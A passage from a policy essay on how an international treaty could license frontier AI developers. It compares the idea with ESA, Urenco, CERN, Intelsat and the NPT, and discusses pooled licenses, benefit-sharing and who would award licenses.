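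In 2024 a report for the EU by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, recommended scrapping ESA's geo-return rule, according to European Spaceflight's *EU Report Advocates for Scrapping ESA Geo-Return Policy*. ESA chose to loosen it instead. In a competition for new rocket companies, it is trying "fair contribution", which reverses the usual order. Companies first put together the best team they can, and each country's payment then depends on how much work its companies won. De Selding reported in *Placing new emphasis on competitiveness, ESA to relax GEO return rules* that some people in the industry doubted governments would accept this.

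A wider reform is unfinished. A working group recommended fewer separate return targets and more flexible programs. In December 2025 Aschbacher wrote that ESA would update its return rules, and in March 2026 des Dorides and colleagues were still calling for a gradual move to awarding contracts on merit. Former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta has proposed keeping geographic return only for research and other work that is not yet commercial.

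### Two ways to share uranium enrichment

European governments faced a problem closer to AI's when they wanted fuel for nuclear power plants, because the technology that enriches uranium for fuel can also enrich it for bombs. In 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed a treaty to develop centrifuges together, and their joint company, Urenco, built plants in all three countries. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco today, and two German energy companies share the rest. A committee of the three governments must decide the most sensitive questions unanimously. Because each country had a plant and the technology, none of them could easily cut off the others.

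Urenco's arrangement also gave spies more places to steal secrets. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons program. Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Under Eurodif, founded in 1973, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden helped pay for a French plant and were to receive enriched uranium in return, but France did not share its enrichment process with them. Sweden soon left, and Iran took over Sweden's share of about 10% and lent France's atomic energy agency $1 billion. After the 1979 revolution, Iran canceled its nuclear plans and later asked for its uranium, which France refused to deliver. The two governments settled their financial dispute in 1991. Iran remained an indirect shareholder but still got no uranium.

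If every member of an AI project got a copy of the weights, as under Urenco's approach, thieves would have more targets. Suppose they had an independent 2% chance per year of stealing each copy. With five copies, they would have a 9.6% chance per year of stealing at least one. Keeping a single copy in the host country would lower that to 2%, but would leave the other members dependent on the host, like Eurodif's minority partners. Two copies in different countries seem a reasonable compromise, because the risk would be about 4% and no single government could cut off everyone else.

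### CERN and Intelsat

Twelve European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in the 1950s. It now has 25 members, which pay according to national income and have one vote each. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results public. CERN tries to spread its contracts among its members, but much less strictly than ESA. For many supply contracts, a company from an underrepresented country that bids within 20% of the lowest offer can win by matching it.

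CERN is an encouraging precedent for a pooled license because many states pay for one very expensive machine in one place without being promised contracts equal in value to their contributions. But discovering a new particle gives no member an immediate commercial or military advantage, as developing a frontier model might. A frontier project could not publish its weights, and its members would expect more than scientific papers in return for their funding.

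Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests Intelsat as a model for developing AGI because Intelsat's product, the first global network of communications satellites, had obvious commercial and strategic value. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries set up Intelsat in 1964 under temporary rules. Votes depended on expected use of the network, which gave the United States 60.1% of the votes at first and never less than 50.5%.

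On the most important decisions, the United States needed another 12.5% of the votes, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For decisions on budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if there was no agreement after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them forever.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent by 1969. Members shared the technical information, and their companies received contracts in proportion to investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped American votes at 40% and took management away from COMSAT, the American company that had run the system.

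Forethought thinks a few allies could start an AGI project quickly on similar terms, with the United States in control at first and its partners gaining influence later. The partners would take a big risk, because the most important decisions might all come before a second agreement gave them that influence. Once the United States had AGI, it would have little reason to give up its majority. Forethought concedes that the United States might be less willing to make this trade if its lead were growing.

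Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* goes further by proposing that the project have a monopoly on developing AGI. A small group of democracies would found it, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes. Smaller states would own part of an American-led project, as in the partnership Belfield proposed. They would need a different voting rule if they wanted a developer that the United States did not control, but they could still borrow Intelsat's rule on contracts.

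### Five states and one training site

"Middle powers" are states other than the United States and China that have large economies or advanced industries. Their own frontier model would cost them about $500 billion over four years, the policy writer Anton Leicht estimates in *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*. Leicht expects the cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay.

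Suppose Japan, Germany, France, Britain and Canada raise the $500 billion and choose a site in France, which has plenty of nuclear power. Half the money buys chips from companies outside the group. The other $250 billion pays for contracts in the five countries, including $100 billion that has to be spent at the site on construction, electricity and operations.

Under strict return, each country gets contracts in proportion to its payment and hosts the same share of the chips. Under loose return, contracts go to the best bids and all the chips go to the French site. In both cases, votes and computing time are divided according to payments. The contract figures for loose return are invented.

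| State | Payment, votes and computing time | Contracts, strict | Contracts, loose | Chips hosted, strict | Chips hosted, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 30% | $75 billion | $45 billion | 30% | 0% |
| Germany | 25% | $62.5 billion | $40 billion | 25% | 0% |
| France | 20% | $50 billion | $120 billion | 20% | 100% |
| Britain | 15% | $37.5 billion | $30 billion | 15% | 0% |
| Canada | 10% | $25 billion | $15 billion | 10% | 0% |

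Strict return is impossible with a single site. France is due $50 billion of contracts, but the work at the site alone comes to $100 billion, or 40% of the total. Even if the other four countries divided the remaining work in exact proportion to their payments, they would get 60% of the contracts for 80% of the payments. Each would have a coefficient of 0.75, below ESA's minimum.

The partners could meet the rule by dividing the chips among five countries, but this would slow training. Japan would have the largest cluster, with 30% of the chips, and a run that takes 100 days on all the chips would take 333 days there. Companies already train models across several data centers, so linking the five sites might recover some of that time. But the chips must keep exchanging results during training, which is much harder between Japan and Canada than within one building. Each site would also need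 its own guards and inspectors.

Rockets are easier to divide than AI training. One country can build the engines, another the boosters and a third the upper stage, and the parts have to come together only once, before launch. Geographic return may make the rocket more expensive, but the parts still fit together. Better methods could eventually make AI training easier to divide too. The AI Alliance, a group founded by IBM and Meta, is studying whether institutions around the world can share frontier development, according to AI Productivity's *AI Alliance Launches Project Tapestry to Build Frontier AI Through Global Coalition*. The project is still at the planning stage.

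ESA's "fair contribution" would cause a different problem by raising France's payment from $100 billion to $240 billion, because French companies win 48% of the contracts under loose return. If votes were still proportional to payments, France would also have nearly half the votes, as well as all the chips on its territory.

The partners would do better to leave the site out of the return calculation. They could apply geographic return to work that can be done anywhere, such as safety testing or collecting data in national languages, and use Intelsat's rule for the rest. The other partners could ask for guaranteed computing time and a second copy of the finished model, kept outside France, in exchange for letting France host the project.

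Voting is easier to arrange. Under simple majority rule, Japan and Germany could decide everything with their combined 55% of the votes. Under a two-thirds rule, they would also need the support of France or Britain, but no country would have a veto. By the earlier measure of concentration, the effective number of governments in control would be about 4.4, so a leader who wanted to misuse the project would have to persuade more people than in a national one.

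### What middle powers are planning

As of December 2026, the closest thing to such a project is the European Future AI Lab. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, European countries have agreed to set it up with private partners to work on frontier models. The lab is due to start in the second quarter of 2027 with more than €1 billion in initial funding, though €1 billion would cover only three or four days of spending at the rate Leicht has in mind.

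Europe has more money for computing. The Paris Peace Forum's *A blueprint for multinational advanced AI development* puts funding at more than €20 billion for the EU's AI Factories, which give companies and researchers access to supercomputers, and for larger "gigafactories". The EU has planned five gigafactories, each with more than 100,000 advanced chips. If those chips were as fast as H100s, 100,000 of them could match Grok 4's training compute in about 145 days. But other users would have to wait, and the project would need many more chips for experiments.

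The blueprint proposes that "AI bridge powers" combine such resources to build competitive models. By its count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count overstates the available talent because it includes people who have already moved to California. *AI Preparedness*, from the European think tank CFG, similarly recommends a "CERN for AI" with partners such as Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India, but lists it as a long-term measure and puts capital markets and computing infrastructure first.

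Companies may start joint projects across borders before governments do. In *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers*, Goldman (2026) describes a deal between Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha as part of a wider effort to offer alternatives to American and Chinese AI. Canada and Germany could jointly sponsor such a company instead of building a laboratory from nothing. In October, Chatham House urged Britain to promote more such cooperation in *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), but nobody has yet announced a project on the scale that Leicht describes.

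### Whether a coalition could catch up

Brookings thinks no coalition of middle powers can come close to American spending, and recommends that they concentrate on uses of AI where security and control matter more than cost. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* also favors buying and deploying systems together. Even Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, invites readers to take the proposal either as a plan or as proof that the idea would never work.

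Money may be less of an obstacle than the comparison with American spending suggests, because a pooled licensee would have to keep up with individual developers, not the whole American industry. Leicht's estimate comes to $125 billion a year, while the five American companies will spend an average of about $140 billion each in 2026. For the five countries in the example, $125 billion is roughly 0.7% of combined GDP. They could afford it, but it would be politically difficult because the total is nearly 20 times what ESA's members promised in 2025, and voters would have to wait years for a result.

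It is also unclear whether $500 billion is the right figure. Belfield projected in 2024 that a frontier run in 2030 could use 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which would take tens of millions of H100-class chips, five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. But Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP. If the leaders stay ahead because of better methods, a coalition could spend the full $500 billion on chips and still be behind. It would have to hire people who know those methods, and American companies would try hard to keep those people.

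The coalition would also depend on American chip designs, which the US government could withhold if it wanted its allies to join an American project instead. The allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, though that would also hurt their own supply of chips.

A licensing treaty could make it easier for the coalition to catch up by limiting how fast the leaders advance. But until it caught up, the coalition would be close behind them and tempted to cut corners on safety, with its five governments demanding results for their $500 billion.

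A pool might also never start work, leaving its license idle like Kiribati's seabed contract. The licensing body could therefore reserve a place for a pool for a year, and issue the license only once the partners had raised the money, secured a site and agreed on who could enter it. States that doubted they could meet these conditions might get more from bargaining for access to the leaders' models.

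## What states without a license receive

Most governments will never sponsor a frontier developer, alone or jointly. Their participation in a licensing treaty still matters, because an unlicensed developer could rent a computing cluster in any country outside the treaty. This gives these governments bargaining power, including those of poorer states in Africa, Asia and Latin America. They can demand licenses of their own, or let others hold the licenses and ask for something in return.

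### What a state gives up by not having a license

A license is worth much more to some states than to others. Suppose a small country would have to spend $10 billion to attempt to build a frontier developer, with a 1% chance of a success worth $100 billion. It would lose $9 billion on average, so almost any benefit would be better than a license. If India had to spend $50 billion for a 30% chance of a success worth $500 billion, its license would be worth $100 billion on average. A uniform package of benefits that satisfied the small country would be far too small to satisfy India.

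Scholefield and colleagues describe benefit-sharing as a way to attract states behind the frontier. Those states would already get a fair amount without a treaty, so benefit-sharing has to offer more than that. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were available in all but a few countries in January 2025, and that most of the world could use free, downloadable models close to the frontier.

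A treaty that required licensees to keep their model weights secret would end the supply of free frontier models. Unlicensed states would lose this existing benefit as well as the right to develop frontier models themselves. The first part of any compensation package would only make up for the loss of the free models.

### The nuclear bargain by article

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best-known example of states accepting a lesser status in exchange for benefits. The main terms, as they appear in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, are:

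- Article I. The states with nuclear weapons (those that had tested one before 1967) may not give them to anyone or help others to make them.
- Article II. All other parties agree not to make or acquire them.
- Article III. Those other parties accept inspections under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). No party may export nuclear material or specialized equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless inspections cover it.
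- Article IV. Every party keeps its right to peaceful nuclear energy. All promise to help with "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.
- Article VI. Every party will negotiate in good faith to end the arms race "at an early date" and to disarm.

States without nuclear weapons made firmer promises than states with them. Inspectors check whether Japan is building a bomb, but vLex's *Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* notes that the inspections apply only to states without nuclear weapons. Articles IV and VI specify no funding or deadlines, and no one rules on whether a state has kept them.

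A precise promise can also fail. Under Article V of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, nuclear powers would share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers hoped to use for digging canals and harbors, without charging for the research. Such explosions never became practical, so states without nuclear weapons gained nothing from the promise. If an AI treaty guaranteed access to a particular model, that guarantee would lose its value within a year or two as newer models replaced it.

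### How well states kept their promises

States without nuclear weapons have mostly kept their side of the bargain, but the record on Article IV is mixed. Japan, South Korea and Canada built large nuclear industries without nuclear weapons, and the IAEA runs technical projects in many poorer countries. But exporters have restricted enrichment technology because it can also make material for bombs. At the 2026 review conference, Iran complained that the United States and Israel had attacked nuclear facilities that were under IAEA inspection. Other states wanted the conference to express concern that Iran had broken its inspection agreement.

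Article VI has a worse record. The world's nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000 today, mainly because the Cold War ended and Washington and Moscow signed bilateral agreements. The last of those agreements, New START, has expired without a successor. All five recognized nuclear powers still have nuclear weapons 56 years after the treaty took effect.

The parties review the treaty about every five years and try to agree on a final document. They last agreed on one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. The 2026 conference ended on May 22 without a document. Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy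 of a Gridlock* (2026) points out that this was the first time three conferences in a row had failed.

The immediate cause of the deadlock at the 2026 NPT Review Conference was a sentence declaring that Iran could never have nuclear weapons, which the United States insisted on and Iran refused. But Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the five nuclear powers, although they were quarreling over much else, had already worked together to weaken the draft's section on disarmament by removing specific commitments. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames their reluctance to discuss disarmament seriously.

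According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the deleted passages covered a successor to New START, a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and the principle that extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely does not entitle the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to keep their weapons indefinitely. The American delegate said Washington had been ready to accept the final draft, which lacked these passages, so even a successful conference would have produced little on disarmament.

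The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty still has 191 parties. Many of them benefit from their neighbors' restraint whether or not the nuclear powers disarm, so they have good reason to stay. Unlicensed states could be in a similar position under an AI treaty. If they were safer inside it than outside, the licensed states could break some of their promises without many members leaving.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

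| | Nuclear technology | Frontier AI | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to other countries | Possible | Possible | Yes |
| Scarce physical input | Enriched uranium | Advanced chips | Yes, while training needs many chips |
| Main peaceful uses | Electricity, medicine | Almost any mental work | No |
| Separating safe from dangerous uses | Power plants and bombs are different machines | One model can do both | No |
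| What the privileged states promise | To negotiate disarmament | To keep developing under rules | No |
| If the supplier stops cooperating | A power plant can run until its fuel is used up | Remote access ends at once | No |

The supply of chips is even more concentrated than that of nuclear equipment. Belfield reports that each sensitive item on the main nuclear exporters' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

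The differences between nuclear technology and AI mostly make a bargain over AI harder. A country can have nuclear electricity without being able to make a bomb, but a model that helps a bank find security flaws can also help a thief find them. Licensees could block dangerous requests, but they would also block some legitimate ones.

An AI treaty would also allow the privileged group to keep advancing. A state that gave up nuclear weapons in 1970 knew roughly what it was giving up, but a state that gave up frontier AI in 2027 might be giving up something far more powerful by 2030. Reviewing the benefits every five years would be much too slow, because at the sixfold annual rate used earlier, the compute needed for a given capability would fall nearly 8,000-fold between reviews.

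### What licensees could share

Dennis and colleagues divide benefit-sharing into development resources (such as compute and training), access to AI systems, and money. States without a license could also receive seats in governance. The ratings below are rough judgments, based partly on the risks and obstacles that Dennis and colleagues describe.

| Benefit | Cost to licensed states | How easily they could withdraw it | Risk of spreading dangerous capability |
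|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access to models | Low to moderate | Very easily | Moderate, but they can monitor use |
| Copies of the weights | Low | Not at all | Very high |
| Cloud compute | High | Very easily | High if recipients train models |
| Money | As agreed | Easily, except for money already paid | Low, unless it buys chips |
| Training for people | Low | Not once people have the skills | Low to moderate |
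| Seats and votes | Little money, some control | With difficulty if the treaty guarantees them | Low if members cannot see trade secrets |

Remote access is the obvious first thing to offer states without a license, but it can be expensive for the people who most need it. In early 2025, sending a million tokens to a leading Claude model and getting a million back cost $18, or about 17% of monthly GDP per person in Ethiopia. Prices have been falling quickly. Companies could charge less in poor countries, though customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price. About a third of the world's people also lack reliable internet access, so in some places building internet cables or power lines would help more than lowering prices.

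Someone would also have to adapt the models to local languages and problems. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would acquire or develop AI systems for people whom companies neglect. Under a tight cap, it could buy access from licensees and specialize in problems such as crop diseases without needing its own license.

Compute is more flexible but more dangerous. Suppose licensees gave each of 100 countries the use of 1,000 H100 chips for a year. At the rental price and chip speed used earlier, this would cost about $1.75 billion in total, and each country could perform 1.3 × 10^25 operations, enough to train a model above the EU's threshold. All 100 states would then have the means to break the treaty. Cloud companies would have to check what recipients were doing, or the treaty could limit recipients to running existing models.

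Money lets recipients choose what they need. In the textbook market used earlier, three licensees could together pay about $1 billion a year in fees, or roughly $1.50 for each of the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty. A share of revenue could be worth much more. If licensees paid 5% of a combined $500 billion in annual revenue, each of those people could receive about $36 a year.

Wealthy governments have a poor record of paying such sums. Only five of 31 donor countries met the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. Companies can also abandon promises to share their profits. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. By early 2025 it was planning to give up that structure to attract investors, and it removed the cap when it reorganized later that year.

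Training people is cheap, and whoever provides the training can't take the skills back. But the people trained may leave the country. Only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022, so a treaty that paid for courses but not for jobs might mostly supply staff to American companies.

Seats in governance may be the hardest benefit to negotiate, although they cost the least money. Trager and colleagues propose an AI organization whose board would include states outside the frontier, leading states, and technical and civil society experts. Board members could decide on risk limits and benefits without seeing training methods. A seat would be worth much less if the licensed states could veto every decision.

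Technology that brings a lagging state close to the leaders could tempt it to race after all. Money for hospitals carries less of this risk than help with training models, which is a good reason to compensate the states nearest the frontier mostly with cash and access.

### Chips in exchange for regulation

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would use the supply of hardware to reward compliance. Its members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states whose regulation an International AI Agency had certified. This resembles Article III of the nuclear treaty, which ties exports to inspections. Belfield would build the system in four phases:

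1. Manufacturers give each chip a unique identity, and companies report every transfer to a registry. Reports from just six companies would be enough to start.
2. Each holder is responsible for its chips until it passes them on, and auditors make random checks.
3. Chips include security features. One measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal, which shows roughly where it is. Another limits how fast chips can communicate, so that nobody can join them into a large training cluster.
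4. Members stop selling the chips to states that do not meet the agency's standards. Those states can buy again once they comply.

The agreement would need only a few founding members, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the chip supply chain. Buyers would have a continuing reason to comply, since chips go out of date within a few years and are hard to stockpile.

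Belfield recognizes that the agreement would encourage smuggling and divide states into haves and have-nots. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent losing access. China might regard the plan as hostile, though Belfield replies that current controls already exclude it, while the agreement would give it a way to regain access.

Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found chip smuggling to be relatively small. Epoch AI has since estimated that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute, which makes the plan look harder to enforce. Falling compute requirements weaken the plan further, as Belfield acknowledges they could.

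The agreement is also less generous than it looks, because a country that can already buy chips gains nothing by complying except avoiding a ban. The agreement would offer more if certified states got guaranteed chip deliveries or lower prices.

One of Belfield's optional chip features would disable a chip unless it kept receiving signed approval from an outside party. This would be useful against smugglers, but it would make recipients more dependent, because a supplier could also shut down a law-abiding country's data centers during a trade dispute. The treaty could require both the supplier and the international agency to agree before anyone withheld approval.

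### Who got access to Claude Mythos

Anthropic considered its Claude Mythos Preview model too dangerous to release to the public because it could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human. On April 7, 2026, the company gave it to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so that they could repair their software first. All 11 have their headquarters in the United States. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) also lists more than 40 other organizations and up to $100 million in usage credits.

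Within ten days, Indian financial technology companies were pressing for access to Mythos to test their own systems, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). FinDev Gateway (2026), which covers financial services for poor people, warned that models like Mythos would probably leave developing countries further behind in dealing with cyber risks.

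The White House initially opposed Anthropic's plan to admit about 70 more organizations. It cited security, and one source also worried that the extra users would leave the government too little computing power, according to a Wall Street Journal report recounted in Futurism's *Myth or Mythos*. Anthropic replied that computing power was not a constraint, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). In June, after weeks of working with the government, Anthropic admitted about 150 new organizations in more than 15 countries.

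Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains how the company chose the participating organizations. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and a successful attack on its software could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

This is a sensible way to prevent the most harm with a limited number of places, and it also helps people outside the chosen countries. When a partner repairs an operating system, a clinic in Malawi that uses it becomes safer. But the method favors large suppliers. A payment system that served everyone in Kenya would reach fewer than 60 million people, and repairs to American software would not fix flaws in the payment system's own code. Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026) names 14 of the chosen countries, based on a Financial Times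 report. India is the only developing country among them, and none is in Africa or Latin America.

On June 12, ten days after the expansion, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign staff, as SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports. Anthropic could not easily separate users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models remained available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern.

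The government lifted the order after 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). A group of American organizations got Mythos 5 back first, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Vetted organizations can now apply for its successor, and the combined price of a million input tokens and a million output tokens has fallen from $150 for Mythos Preview to $48. Access became wider and cheaper within months, as supporters of benefit-sharing would hope. But a state that relied on it would have to plan for losing it in an afternoon, even if the state and the company had both followed the rules.

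### What governments have asked for

Governments in the global South have mostly asked for resources and a say in how AI is governed. African governments meeting in Kigali in April 2025 called for a $60 billion AI fund for the continent. In July the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, asked for fair access to AI and a central role for the United Nations. India made access to computing power and data a theme of the summit it hosted in February 2026.

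China presents itself as a champion of these demands. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 made shared benefits a basic principle, and in July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably be based in Shanghai. China has commercial and diplomatic reasons to do this, as the United States has for promoting American AI abroad. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that the rivalry between the two countries strongly affects how AI's benefits spread.

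The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to create a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue gives every member state a place to speak but no power over developers. Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a fund of about $3 billion to help developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure. For comparison, Dennis and colleagues cite a 2024 American partnership that pledged $100 million.

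None of these requests includes an offer to give up frontier development. The governments want AI's benefits for reasons of fairness or development, and may object if licensed states treat those benefits as compensation for accepting a restriction. China is also an awkward representative for states without licenses, because it would expect to receive licenses itself. Its interests would diverge from Kenya's once negotiators discussed what licensees owed everyone else.

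### Whether promises can bind a state that is far ahead

A licensed state has a selfish reason to keep its promises as long as breaking them would cost it more than providing the promised benefits. Suppose the benefits cost $25 billion a year. If breaking its promise would lose the state $40 billion a year in sales to the other countries and $20 billion worth of help in finding unlicensed developers, it would keep paying. If better AI later let it find those developers alone and replace most of its foreign customers and suppliers, the loss might fall to $10 billion, and it would have little reason to continue.

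A large lead could also make the promise easier to keep. If the licensed state's economy grew tenfold, $25 billion a year would matter much less to it. The state might therefore keep a promise to pay a fixed sum but break a promise to share its income or give access to the most powerful models. Dennis and colleagues expect disputes over sharing to be worst when AI is most strategically important, which is also when the benefits would be worth most.

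A broken promise could leave recipients worse off than no promise at all. A country that ran its hospitals on a foreign model might not have trained its own engineers, and the supplier could threaten to cut off access unless the country changed its vote at the UN. Unlicensed states should therefore prefer benefits that are hard to withdraw. Suppose a benefit is worth $10 billion a year for ten years, but after each year there is a 20% chance that the supplier ends it for good. The expected total is about $45 billion, so receiving $50 billion in advance would be better than a promise of $100 billion.

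Shares in the licensees are another option. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a group of governments could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. The payments would grow with the companies' profits, and no parliament would have to approve them each year. A company's home government could still tax or seize the shares, but doing so would also alarm other investors.

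Recipients would also be safer with more than one supplier. If a country's hospitals could switch between an American and a Chinese model, neither government could easily use access to pressure the country. Smaller states therefore have another reason to want licensees that answer to different governments, though this protection would fail if those governments agreed to act together.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which a majority of the parties could choose a limited extension. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, and the states without nuclear weapons lost their chance to make renewal depend on disarmament. They can still withdraw on three months' notice, but few would gain much by doing so. States without AI licenses would likewise gain little by leaving an AI treaty once the licensees were years ahead. They will have the most influence before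 they sign, so they should insist then on payment in advance and on a treaty that expires unless they vote to renew it.

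## Who awards the licenses and on what terms they are held

A developer that narrowly lost a license contest, or a state that had accepted benefits instead of a license, would want to know who scored the contest and whether anyone could change the result. Treaty designers can choose among four main kinds of awarding body.

### Four kinds of awarding body

The simplest option is a founding list, in which the treaty names the first licensees. States know who those licensees will be before they sign, but such lists are hard to change. The UN Charter of 1945 still names "the Republic of China" and "the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics" as permanent members of the Security Council, although the People's Republic of China took over the Chinese seat in 1971 and Russia took over the Soviet seat in 1991. A list of companies would go out of date much faster. One written in 2025 would have included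 xAI, which is now a division of SpaceX.

A council of states with weighted votes could add and remove licensees. Who controls the council depends on both the weights and the majority required. Suppose the United States and China have 25% of the votes each, the EU has 15%, India has 10% and everyone else shares 25%. If an award needs 60%, the United States and China can block it together but not alone. If it needs 80%, either can block it alone. The United States can already do this at the International Monetary Fund, where it has about 16.5% of the votes and the biggest decisions need 85%. Council members would also trade favors. The United States might vote for a Chinese applicant in return for China's vote for an American one, regardless of what the inspectors thought of either applicant.

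A technical commission would be harder to bargain with. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates satellite orbits, has a 12-member Radio Regulations Board. States elect the members, who must act as "custodians of an international public trust" instead of representing their countries. A similar board could judge whether an applicant protects its model weights. It would have less authority to decide how much extra risk is worth accepting to give Africa a licensee, because that is a political question.

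The fourth option is for national regulators to license their own companies and recognize one another's licenses, much as under the proposal by Trager and colleagues to certify states. Recognition would last only as long as the regulators trusted one another. Regulators around the world relied heavily on American approval of Boeing's 737 MAX. After its second crash, in March 2019, China and the EU grounded the plane before the United States did, and the EU's agency carried out its own review before letting it fly again. Recognition alone also doesn't limit the total number of licenses. If five regulators each license two companies, there are ten licensees, so to keep to a cap, the states would first have to agree on a quota for each regulator.

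The best arrangement for a capped regime is probably a commission that awards the licenses and a council that can reject its awards. If rejection required 60% of the votes in the example above, the United States and China would need another 10% to keep out an applicant they both opposed. The council should not be able to admit an applicant that the commission had rejected on safety grounds. The two governments might still insist on a veto. If the treaty gave them one, it should at least require them to use it publicly and explain why.

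### India and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

An awarding body can publish criteria and admit whoever meets them, or it can judge each case individually. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporters that exempted India from its trade ban in 2008, has tried to do some of both.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed after India's 1974 nuclear test and decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The United States wanted to exempt India from the group's export rules, but Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and a few others resisted. They gave way in September 2008 after India restated its voluntary promise not to test again. The exemption applied to India by name and set no conditions that Pakistan could meet to get the same treatment.

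India applied to join the group itself in May 2016, and Pakistan applied within days. The group considers a published list of factors, including whether the applicant belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty or an equivalent agreement. None of these factors is a requirement, so India's supporters could argue that its overall record was good enough. China replied that the group should first agree on a rule for all applicants outside the treaty. Later that year the group's former chairman, Rafael Grossi, circulated a draft with nine commitments that such applicants could make. The members did not agree on it, and neither India nor Pakistan had joined by 2025.

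Judging India's case separately produced a deal in 2008 that a general rule would probably have prevented, but it also left Pakistan with an obvious grievance. China may have called for a general rule on principle, but doing so also suited its ally Pakistan, and asking for criteria can delay a decision indefinitely. States in an AI treaty will be tempted to make a similar exception if a powerful state offers to join in exchange for a license that its developer hasn't qualified for. They could allow exceptions, provided they wrote each one as a condition that another applicant could also meet.

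### How Washington controlled releases in 2026

The American government ruled on the release of several frontier models in the summer of 2026 without publishing any criteria. These decisions did not cover training, but they show how an awarding body can work when nobody outside it knows the rules.

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which disclaims any licensing requirement. The order invites developers to work with the government to choose "trusted partners" that would get early access to the most capable models. It also includes the standard clause that it creates no rights enforceable in court. In a post quoted by PBS, the White House said that oversight of all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation."

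Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued an order against foreign users, which led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. Anthropic later said the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). When Commerce withdrew the controls on June 30, it told the company by letter that a license was "no longer required", Cybersecurity News reports. Anthropic had therefore needed a license, but only under export law and for foreign users.

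OpenAI showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 and, on June 26, at the government's request, released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8. The Center for American Progress thinks OpenAI complied because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. That is a reasonable inference, though OpenAI described only a request.

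In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun deciding which companies could use new frontier models early, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to a reposted copy of *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Both accounts could be true, because a government that can remove a model from the market can make companies wait without a formal approval process.

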